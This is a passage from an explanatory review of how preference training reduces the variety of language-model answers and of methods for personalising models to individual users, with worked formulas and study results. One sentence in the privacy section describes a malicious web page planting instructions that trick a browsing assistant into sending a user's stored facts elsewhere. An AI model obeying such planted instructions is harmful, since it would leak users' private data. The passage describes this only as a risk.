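Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting probabilities. If the pretrained model gives comfort a 70% probability and both endings are equally good, $\gamma = 2$ raises that to 84% and $\gamma = 5$ to nearly 99%. The measured values of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in this formula, since they depend on the rating scale and on how likelihood is measured. The bonus matters most for requests such as jokes and eulogies, where many answers are about equally good and familiarity can decide between them.

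Calling all of this "bias" may be too strong. When two answers are equally correct, a rater can reasonably prefer the one with familiar wording because it is easier to follow, so some of the measured $\alpha$ could reflect real quality. It is also unclear whether a quick choice between two texts expresses a settled preference. But the sharpening is the same whatever the reason for the choice.

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the request instead of the training. In their method, called verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, rather than for one joke. A sharpened model tends to give the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with a well-worn one. When the request is for a range of jokes, the typical response is a varied set. Asked to name a US state, models mostly gave one of a few, such as California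 or Texas. But when asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

In creative writing, the method produced answers that were, by one measure, 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from a direct request, and it recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. More capable models gained more. Companies have since replaced the tested models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

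Asking for probabilities may not be why verbalized sampling produces more varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking a model for all the answers it can give. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92.8% with the simple request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. With either method, the granddaughter would benefit from asking for several endings at once.

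### Similar answers from different models

A user who dislikes one assistant's answers gains little by switching if other assistants give similar ones. *Artificial Hivemind*, cited earlier on repetition within one model, also tested how similar different models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues selected 26,070 real messages to GPT-4 that have no single right answer. More than half ask for creative writing, and about 15% ask for ideas. On a sample of 100, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

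Some answers matched word for word. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Agreement between models in the same family isn't very surprising, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases.

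The averages are harder to interpret than the examples. Answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so the lower end of the range is roughly what we would expect from models with different ideas. The models' answers also overlap but are far from interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and found that the 50 most alike came from about 8 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be 1 if the models' answers were completely separate and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer.

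Individual models also still repeat themselves. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set of 15 models, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. This is consistent with the original result, although the requests were different from those used originally.

*Artificial Hivemind* tested six leading reward models on 750 rated answers and found that they matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. Models acting as judges had the same weakness. Agreement with human ratings was also worse among answers of similar quality.

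Part of that drop is probably statistical. If a set of answers is almost equally good, there is little difference for any score to track, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are widely scattered. The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models are especially bad at judging matters of taste. But even small errors matter here. If people like two endings equally and a reward model wrongly scores one of them 0.2 higher, then at $\beta = 0.1$ an assistant that chose between them evenly before training will choose the higher-scored one 88% of the time afterward.

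### Where the narrowing begins

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of this sameness is already present before preference training, which researchers usually blame for it. The open models they studied go through instruction tuning on examples of good answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

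After each training stage, Fortier and colleagues gave four of these models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After instruction tuning, before the models had learned from any comparisons, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. The later stages raised it only modestly.

They then tested whether instruction tuning creates the sameness or brings out something already there. They trained a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics or used the images they expected for those topics. One image still clearly dominated the trained model's metaphors for each of four topics (time, nostalgia, doubt and language), while its metaphors for hope were more varied.

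Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When that metaphor used the model's most common image, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. They also tried implausible images, such as time as a sandwich, but the model adopted none of these. Its most common image for time was still a river, at 48%.

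Finally, they tested pretrained models with no further training. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence comparing time to something, the Llama model's metaphors ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that sentence, as a chatbot might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The same opening led two other pretrained models to compare time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases.

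Instruction tuning can introduce convergence in a model's answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify convergence, but their model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data, well under 1% of the examples. A developer whose training data happen to repeat a phrase could easily introduce a new cliché by accident.

The test on pretrained models also has a less pessimistic interpretation. Pretraining teaches a model which text tends to follow which, and conventional metaphors probably tend to follow a cheerful offer of help. On this reading, the model's metaphors are varied in general but narrow after that opening. Consistent with this, Fortier and colleagues found that less conventional examples in the prompt made the output moderately more varied. The experiments cover metaphors on five topics, and the training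 tests used a single model, so they can't show how much of the sameness in eulogies or travel advice begins in pretraining.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss of variety from the pretrained model onwards. It compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 kinds of task. The "Think" version was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples written by just two other models. The "Instruct" version started from Think's instruction-tuned model and was trained on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped instruction tuning and DPO and was trained only by reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning, in percentage points of the pretrained model's level.

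| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

This supports Fortier and colleagues on timing, since most of the loss comes before the models learn from comparisons. It fits less well with the idea that post-training only reveals what the model learned in pretraining. Training on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. The Instruct version still lost 23 points when it was trained on comparisons. A GPT model made some of those comparisons, so we can't attribute the whole loss to human taste.

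Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which weren't worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues discarded incorrect programs on one programming test, only 38% of the drop in variety remained. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% remained. The trained models also seemed to write better stories. A judging model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, though the variety of their stories fell by 63%. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. The judge was itself a trained language model, and it may have the same bias toward typical text that reduced the variety.

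The sameness can be hard to notice in a single answer. Think's stories used a much wider vocabulary than the pretrained model's, but were much more similar to one another in meaning. A family could receive two eulogies that share hardly a phrase but present the same ideas in the same order.

### Training that keeps variety

If the choice of training examples can reduce variety, it can also restore it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability that two independent answers to the same request are the same. When people split 60 to 40 between two endings, this probability is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. For a model that splits 98 to 2, it is about 0.96. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives a score of about 1.85, whereas a model as varied as people would score 1.

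They used four small models to answer questions from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers repeated more often than the respondents' did. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four models had ratios close to 1. For a collection of human-written computer programs, they measured how similar two programs were instead of whether the two matched exactly, and the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models' programs were therefore more varied than the human-written ones, and training moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

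They also proved that the gap between the two probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. So a model that learns the full spread of people's answers well enough must also get their variety right. This is the main difference from preference training, where extra comparisons only bring the assistant closer to a target that is already too narrow. A developer who wants eulogies as varied as people's could train on many real ones. But the model would learn only the variety among the people who wrote them, and it would miss how the village writes eulogies if none came from there.

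Other methods change what the training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes DivPO, which filters the training data to keep good but rare answers. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed alongside their findings on steerability, trains on many valid answers to the same task instead of a single best one. They report that models trained this way often covered more of the valid answers and adjusted better to examples in the context than the pretrained or instruction-tuned versions did.

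DARLING, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, multiplies an answer's quality score by a measure of how much its meaning differs from other answers to the same request. For example, a common story ending that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for distinctness gets 0.16. An unusual ending that scores 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.63, so training favours it despite its lower quality score. Unusual nonsense still scores close to zero, because its quality is close to zero. DARLING's developers report that answers in creative writing and instruction following became both better and more novel than with training on quality alone. The models also solved more competition mathematics problems, perhaps because they had tried a wider range of approaches during training.

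### Variety across answers and fit to one person

None of these methods gives the granddaughter what she wants, because they add variety across many answers and she needs only one. An assistant that offered comfort in a random 70% of eulogies would be exactly as varied as the population, but it would ignore her instructions. An assistant that followed them would write a plain ending every time she asked, so it would look repetitive by Jiang and colleagues' measure, which compares answers to identical requests.

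The sharpening that hurts people with unusual tastes can help them when they state those tastes in the request, because the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the request as well as the answer. When the request includes "no consolation, please", most raters will presumably prefer the eulogy that complies. If 90% do, at $\beta = 0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the plain ending by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The request now contains what was hidden context for the reward model. This works only if the training includes enough such requests and the reward model scores them correctly.

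Variety is more useful to a person who can't say in advance what she wants but will recognise it when she sees it. If an assistant writes plain and comforting endings equally often, five independent drafts have a 97% chance of including at least one plain ending. After the training that shifted the split to 98 to 2 in favour of comforting endings, the chance is about 10%.

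## Methods for fitting a model to one person

If the granddaughter picks one of five drafts, her choice is also evidence about what she will want next time. A system can keep such evidence in several forms:

| Method | What goes in | What the system stores | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and written profiles | A description of the user's wishes | A short text | The shared model's answer, with that text in its context |
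| Retrieved memory | Past conversations and files | The texts and a search index | The shared model's answer, with a few relevant passages in its context |
| Extra weights for each user | Texts she wrote or answers she liked | A small set of weights | An answer from a model altered for her |
| Personal reward model | Her choices between answers | A few numbers, or a small set of weights | Scores that select drafts or guide training |

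A written instruction such as "no consolation" takes the fewest resources of any method, and the user can read, correct or delete it. But it covers only what the user thinks to write.

Retrieved memory can cover more. OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in February 2024, and an assistant can also search saved conversations. Suppose she asked for a condolence card last year and deleted a line about "a better place". A search for "eulogy" might not find a conversation about a card. If it does, the model still has to infer why she deleted the line and whether that reason applies to her grandmother.

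Extra weights can pick up habits that are hard to describe, such as the rhythm of her sentences. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the shared model's weights alone and adds a small correction for each user $u$. For a table of weights $W$, the correction is the product of two thin tables:

$$W_u = W + B_u A_u$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With $B_u$ eight columns wide and $A_u$ eight rows high, the correction has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reduces the number per user further for reward models by giving all users the same $B$, which holds the common directions of change, so that only $A_u$ is personal. The drawback is that no one, including her, can read the weights to check what they contain.

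### A reward model for each person

The standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. Training a separate one from scratch for each person would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make. Low-rank methods avoid this by assuming that tastes differ along a few shared dimensions, so that each person's reward is a weighted mix of $K$ shared scores:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\, r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\, r_K(x,y)$$

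The chance that she prefers answer A to answer B then follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, with her own rewards in place of the common ones:

$$P_u(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{u,k}\,[r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)]\Big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Suppose the shared dimensions are comfort, humour and length. For both the granddaughter and her sister, draft A scores 2, 0 and 1 on these dimensions, and draft B scores 0, 1 and 0. The granddaughter's weights are −1, 1 and 0, so A gets −2 and B gets 1, and the predicted chance that she picks A is about 5%. Her sister's weights are 1, 0 and 1, so A gets 3 and B gets 0, and the predicted chance that the sister picks A is about 95%.

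Real dimensions don't come with names. In the version that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes, an existing reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and training looks for $K$ directions in that space that best explain how people choose. *LoRe* (2025) proceeds in three steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many users.
2. Fit the shared dimensions and all those users' weights together, so as to make their actual choices as probable as possible.
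3. For a new user, hold the dimensions fixed and fit only her weights to a few comparisons.

The last step is easy because the only unknowns are her $K$ weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that a company can train the large shared part on powerful central computers while each user's small part is learned locally.

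Small design choices affect which people a model can fit. In *LoRe*, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one dimension rewards comfort, the lowest weight the granddaughter can have on it is zero, which means she is indifferent to comfort. The system can represent her dislike of it only if another dimension rewards plainness, and it will learn such a dimension only if enough other users share her dislike.

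### Why a few comparisons can be enough

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information. If a person's taste has five dimensions, and it is enough to place the weight on each at one of four levels, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible tastes. Telling them apart takes 10 bits, so ten ideal comparisons could identify her taste if she always chose consistently. If she picks the answer she prefers only 80% of the time, each choice conveys at most about 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 36 comparisons. A reward model with 4,096 separate weights for each person would need at least 29,000 comparisons at the same precision and the same 80% rate.

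These are lower limits, since real comparisons are rarely ideal. If the system already has a reliable estimate of the length she likes, asking her to compare two drafts that differ mainly in length adds little information. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* therefore chooses each new pair based on how uncertain its current estimate of her preferences is.

A handful of choices usually fits many different sets of weights. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps track of this uncertainty. A network called an encoder reads a person's comparisons $C_u$ and produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid C_u)$ over a short list of numbers $z$ that describes her taste. A second network scores answers for any given $z$. Training maximises, in its basic form,

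$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{her choices} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours descriptions that predict what she chose. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from $p(z)$, a starting distribution shared by everyone. The network therefore learns to apply shrinkage itself, giving a person with few comparisons a vague description close to the typical one.

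*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines an encoder with a set of shared dimensions. Nothing has to be fitted for a new user, because the encoder reads her comparisons and estimates a distribution for her. The system then uses that distribution to derive her weights on the shared dimensions.

### A taste outside the shared dimensions

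This method needs fewer comparisons, but it can't learn a preference for anything its features don't measure. Suppose the granddaughter compares two drafts that differ only in whether they include the village's greeting. Both have the same comfort, humour and length, so every difference in the formula is zero and it predicts a 50% chance whatever her weights are. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would change only the weights.

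The system may also learn a preference she doesn't have. If the drafts with the proper greeting happened to be longer, her choices would suggest that she prefers long eulogies.

Developers can add dimensions, but with 50 of them, the minimum number of comparisons in the earlier calculation rises from 36 to about 360. A taste that only one user in a million has would still not get its own dimension, because it explains almost none of the choices in the training data. Variational preference learning is more flexible, because the effect of $z$ can depend on the request, but its networks also learn only the distinctions present in earlier users' choices.

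Low-rank methods flatten people's preferences, though much less than a single score for everybody does. They work best for preferences that differ from the average but are still shared by many people, such as a dislike of being consoled. Someone who needs a greeting particular to one village would do better to state it in an instruction, because very few other people share that need.

### Learning a person's taste as she asks questions

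In October 2026, Puech and colleagues published one of the most recent methods, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system has six written prompts, each for a teaching style such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or Socratic questions. It describes each student by seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh is the weight given to another model's judgment of which style suits the question. Each time the student chooses between two answers, the system updates its estimate of these numbers and picks the next two styles. In the study, simulated students each asked a tutor 24 questions.

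Picking styles at random causes some avoidable loss. The table shows how much of that loss each approach removed for three sets of new students. The last two rows are ideals that the researchers calculated after seeing how each student would respond to every question.

| Approach | Eight new profiles | 350 mixed profiles | 350 profiles with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
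| Full method | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best two styles for each student | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| Best seven numbers for each student | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The full method falls 36 or 37 points short of the last row, presumably mostly because it starts with no information about the student and has only 24 questions to learn from. No fixed description by those seven numbers could gain the remaining 15 to 19 points, and some of that is noise, because the simulated students' choices partly depended on which answer came first. In this test, slow learning accounted for more of the lost points than the limited description did.

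However, the small menu of styles makes the description look better than it would elsewhere. A student who dislikes numbered lists can avoid the styles that use them, but she can't ask for a step-by-step answer in prose.

Learning from earlier students helped more as their number grew. Compared with learning about each student alone, the full method's loss was 14% to 16% lower over the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% lower over the last quarter. This benefit depends on people having something in common. In a simulation where they had nothing in common, using earlier users' data raised the loss by 13%. The harm disappeared when the system first checked whether that data improved its predictions.

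Two of the researchers also read the simulated students' profiles and judged which answer the student would prefer in 204 pairs. Their choices matched those of the language model that played the students in 74% and 73% of cases, but matched each other's in only 70%. Even careful people often can't tell from a description which answer someone would prefer.

### What two benchmarks measure

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify which of two good answers suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the person's own criteria, answers that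 followed the list averaged almost 5 out of 5, while those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

The best result across the three topics was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on the lifestyle questions. Random guessing would give 50%. But the model had no information about the person, so the figure shows how well general good taste predicts personal taste. Some personal criteria are close to common sense, such as advising a worker to talk to their supervisor. The answers that avoided the list also scored slightly lower for helpfulness, which may have made them easier to identify.

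When the same model received the person's true criteria, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the model had also written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria. Still, the result suggests that applying a stated preference is much easier than working one out. Adding items from the person's history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, the reward models did better, often better than with no history at all.

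Methods designed for personalisation did no better. With user profiles and an 8-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning scored between 63% and 71%. PAL, which describes each user as a mix of a few prototypes, scored between 52% and 57%. The benchmark has only one question per person, which made it a hard test for these methods. Ma and colleagues also had to adapt both methods to use a text profile instead of a user's past choices, so the scores don't show how well either method learns from such choices.

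Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had more data on each person. They picked users with long histories of writing texts such as headlines, abstracts and product reviews. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote up to 30 drafts of a new text for each user, and another model selected one. They measured success with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences the selected draft shares with the text the user wrote.

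A 4-billion-parameter model, given a description of the user, compared headline drafts two at a time. It picked the draft with the higher overlap 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. A smaller model with extra weights trained for each user selected drafts with an overlap score of 0.179, against 0.155 for random selection in that comparison. Across all five kinds of text, such models achieved between 51% and 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

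The target was overlap with the user's own text, so the study doesn't show that users would prefer the selected drafts. A journalist might like a headline that shares no words with the one she wrote. A larger general model that saw the user's history also failed to predict overlap, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with it. Both models may be bad at judging personal style, or word overlap may be a poor measure of it.

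The study is more informative about why training on one person often goes wrong. When Zhang and He trained per-user models in the ordinary way, the models for a quarter of the users in the product-review task gave nearly the same score to every draft. Their remedy was to have the model predict both a draft's score $\mu$ and its own uncertainty $\sigma^2$. If $y$ is the true score, the main part of the loss is

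$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A large $\sigma^2$ reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the first term penalizes setting it high everywhere. Training therefore puts less weight on examples that the model can't predict. After this change, no user's model failed in that way. But with only a tenth of each user's history, the gain on headlines almost vanished.

Selecting among drafts also fails when none of them is suitable. If preference training has made plain endings rare, the granddaughter's personal reward model might give the highest score to a eulogy with the plain ending she wants, but there might be no such draft to score.

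### Where to keep a private fact

A few weights for comfort and humour can't encode the nickname a woman's grandmother gave her, so the system has to store it as text or in model weights trained on it. If a company trained its next shared model on her conversations, that model might memorise the nickname and reveal it to a stranger.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006. In its simplest form, it requires that for any person and any possible outcome of training,

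$$\Pr[\text{outcome} \mid \text{her data included}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{outcome} \mid \text{her data left out}]$$

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Developers usually achieve a slightly looser version by capping how far any one person's data can move the weights and then adding random noise.

Suppose a model trained without her data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the nickname when someone asks for it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Even with $\varepsilon = 8$, a much weaker guarantee, the limit is about 0.3%. The limit applies no matter who asks, so the shared weights can't reliably give the nickname to the granddaughter either.

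Local facts are different because many people know them. For a group of $n$ people, the factor in the formula becomes $e^{n\varepsilon}$. If 14 villagers mention the same greeting and $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 1.2 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into a certainty. The guarantee then no longer rules out the model learning the greeting, although the noise might still prevent it.

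Putting the nickname in the context avoids the limit, because differential privacy restricts what the model learns from her data during training, not how it uses text she supplies. The shared model can learn from millions of people how to use a pet name in a eulogy, and a private store can provide the name itself. A personal set of weights could also hold the name, and deleting her file would be much easier than removing a fact from a shared model.

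But storing intimate facts creates risks. Someone could steal them, or a court could demand them. The assistant could bring up a fact in the wrong conversation, perhaps while her sister is reading the screen. If the assistant can browse the web, a malicious page might contain instructions that trick it into sending stored facts elsewhere. Keeping the facts on her own device helps, but if the model runs on a company's servers, any fact it uses still has to go there. Some of the facts, such as the grandmother's last illness, are about other people who never agreed to have them stored.

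In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) warns that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless. Kirk and colleagues consider such profiling more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour than when users state their wishes.

### Personal or pooled training

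Gârbacea nevertheless argues that developers should train models on individual preferences, because pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Arithmetic supports her argument. If people split 60 to 40 on ten unrelated matters of taste, only 0.6% are in the majority on all ten. Real tastes are related, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still be in the minority on at least one.

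She also goes too far in claiming that personalisation helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off, given the harm from borrowed data in Puech and colleagues' simulation. As evidence of the benefits, she cites improvements of 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark. On its writing tasks, this benchmark compares a model's output with text the user wrote, and it has the same weakness as Zhang and He's measure.

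The best personal methods also pool data across people. A low-rank reward model learns its shared dimensions from everyone's comparisons, and a new user needs to make few comparisons only because earlier users made many. Gârbacea's argument counts against compressing everyone's choices into one score, not against pooling itself.

One objection is that personalisation makes an AI system less accountable, because a regulator can't easily find out how it treats people if everyone gets a different version. Gârbacea's answer is to personalise style, tone and level of detail while keeping accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which the law forbids some kinds of personalisation, each company adds its own limits, and users decide the rest.

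These boundaries are clear for a eulogy but less clear for medicine. If a patient asks an assistant never to mention survival rates, it can comply without saying anything false, but she may then choose a treatment she would otherwise have refused. The fitting method also affects how thoroughly an inspector can audit a system. An inspector can test five taste weights across their whole range, but can't test every profile that users might write.

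A second objection is that a system that has learned what a person likes can use that to influence them. Gârbacea replies that pooled training manipulates people too, by making them more alike. This reply is weak, because a shared default can't exploit a particular person's grief or loneliness. Her practical proposals are better, especially that users should be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. They would not solve the subtler problem that a reward model trained on quick choices learns what people pick, which may not be good for them. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one they learn best from.

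The strength of the objection about cost depends on what the system stores. Five weights per user take 20 bytes, so a billion users' weights would fit on a laptop. A LoRA correction to 100 tables of the size described earlier takes about 13 megabytes, or 13 petabytes for a billion users, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such corrections from a single graphics processor. Generating many drafts is more expensive. In Zhang and He's tests, writing one draft took about 1.5 seconds and scoring it took 2.3 milliseconds, so choosing among 30 drafts required almost 30 times as much computing as writing one.

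Personalization also takes work from users, who spend time rating answers and correcting profiles. Kirk and colleagues point out that this work may fall most heavily on minority communities, because the default model suits them least.

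## What personalisation achieves when real people are measured

Most tests of personalisation use invented users. A language model writes a profile, plays the person it describes and often marks the results. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) instead used real people to study three steps: working out facts about a user, deciding which facts matter to a request, and writing the answer. They took 550 conversations by 50 users from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and paid people to judge each step.

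### Working out facts about a user

A model read real and invented conversations and listed lasting facts and preferences about the users, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators then judged 1,983 of these statements. The share they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for the invented ones. Invented users are easier to describe, perhaps because their conversations are written to reveal a profile.

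Of the doubtful statements, 53.9% were over-generalisations. For example, a model inferred that someone was learning French because she had asked for one translation. Another 20.3% lacked evidence in the conversation, and in 16.1% the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. It credited one person with five years of marketing experience that belonged to the applicant in a fictional cover letter. Similarly, a model might record a woman as devout because she asked for a prayer to read at her devout grandmother's funeral.

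These errors are the opposite of flattening. In terms of the shrinkage formula, the system gives too much weight to a single observation of the user and too little to what is true of most users. For example, most people who ask for one translation aren't learning the language.

To check the statements, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments and sent every statement it flagged back to the first model to revise or remove. In a trial on 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. In a separate test, the classifier caught 93% of the problematic statements, but about four in ten of those it flagged were fine. These false alarms do little harm, because the model can keep a statement that has support. However, the model can also make a statement acceptable by making it useless. For example, "User once asked for a French translation"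 is safe but would hardly ever improve an answer.

### Deciding which facts matter

The annotators and five models also judged whether a fact about the user should affect the answer to a request, across 3,969 pairs of facts and requests. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the pairs, while the models said yes to between 40% and 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models and 0.43 among the annotators, but only 0.30 between the models and the annotators. So asking a second model to check the first wouldn't reveal the problem.

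Suppose an assistant has stored 100 facts about the granddaughter, and 20 of them matter for the eulogy. At its measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models, would pick about 45 facts, 28 of them irrelevant. A search for facts similar to the request in wording or meaning did worse than any of the models.

Training on the annotators' judgments made a small model much more selective. Before training, it treated a user's being "a creative individual" as a reason to change the answer to a factual question about musical scales, and afterwards it didn't. Given the same 100 facts, the trained model would pick about 22, of which 9 would be irrelevant. It would also miss six or seven of the 20 relevant facts, while Claude would miss three. This trade-off is good for most requests, but bad if the model misses a fact such as that the user can't stand being consoled.

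### Strangers' verdicts on personalised answers

For the last step, the five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as equal to or worse than the generic one, and the average rating was 3.18. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated slightly above neutral, while two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, wrote worse answers when they personalised.

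Models that judged the same answers rated them higher than people did, with averages from 3.4 to 4.0, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.38 with people's. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators hardly cared whether an answer did this. A developer who relied on those models' ratings could easily end up with an assistant that keeps reminding people of the facts it has stored about them.

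The human judges were three paid participants recruited through Prolific, rather than the users themselves. The questions came from a separate collection of instructions, so the judges had to guess what a stranger would want from an answer to a question the stranger never asked. They agreed with one another only modestly (0.31).

The 54.6% is therefore weak evidence about idiosyncratic needs. An outsider may see nothing special in a eulogy that leaves out the line about a better place, while the granddaughter would notice at once. Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally be the judge. Their result casts more doubt on studies that rely on model judges, because it shows that these judges can give higher scores where a human reader sees no improvement.

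### Choosing films and books on someone's behalf

A user can ignore a clumsy answer, but she has less chance to correct an agent that chooses for her. Matz and colleagues measured two things that might change when people delegate their choices. Distinctiveness is how much a person's choices differ from other people's, and they measured it by how unpopular the chosen items were. Diversity is the range of one person's own choices. One of their measures, topical diversity, asks how evenly the choices are spread over categories:

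$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of choices in category $i$ and $k$ is the number of categories. Someone who picks two films from each of five genres scores 1, and someone who picks eight comedies and two dramas scores 0.31. A person's choices can be distinctive without being diverse, as when someone watches only obscure Westerns.

Their Study 1 used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, either as a generic agent with no information about the user or as a personalised agent given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line summary of their posts. Study 2, the experiment with catalogues of films, books and podcasts described earlier, used agents running on GPT-5-mini. The table gives effect sizes relative to the human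 baseline in each study. "Psychological diversity" means variety in the personalities of a page's followers in Study 1, and variety in the items' descriptions in Study 2.

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Study 1, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Study 2, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
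| Study 2, personalised | +0.74 | no reliable difference | −0.18 |

In both studies, personalisation removed most or all of the bias towards popular items, and the personalised agent's choices were less varied than the generic agent's.

Study 1's results are hard to interpret because its baseline used coin flips in place of human choices. Each flip decided between two pages that the user followed, since nobody had asked the user to choose between them. Anyone choosing by a consistent principle, including the user, would probably produce a narrower list than a coin does. Study 2 deserves more weight because it compared the agents with choices that people actually made, and the narrowing it found was small.

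The agents mostly failed to find out which people had unusual tastes, so the +0.74 is less encouraging for those people than it looks. Participants who chose obscure items were generally no more likely than other participants to receive obscure items from their agents. An agent that gives everyone niche films will score well on distinctiveness, but it will serve fans of blockbusters badly and may give fans of Westerns the wrong niche films.

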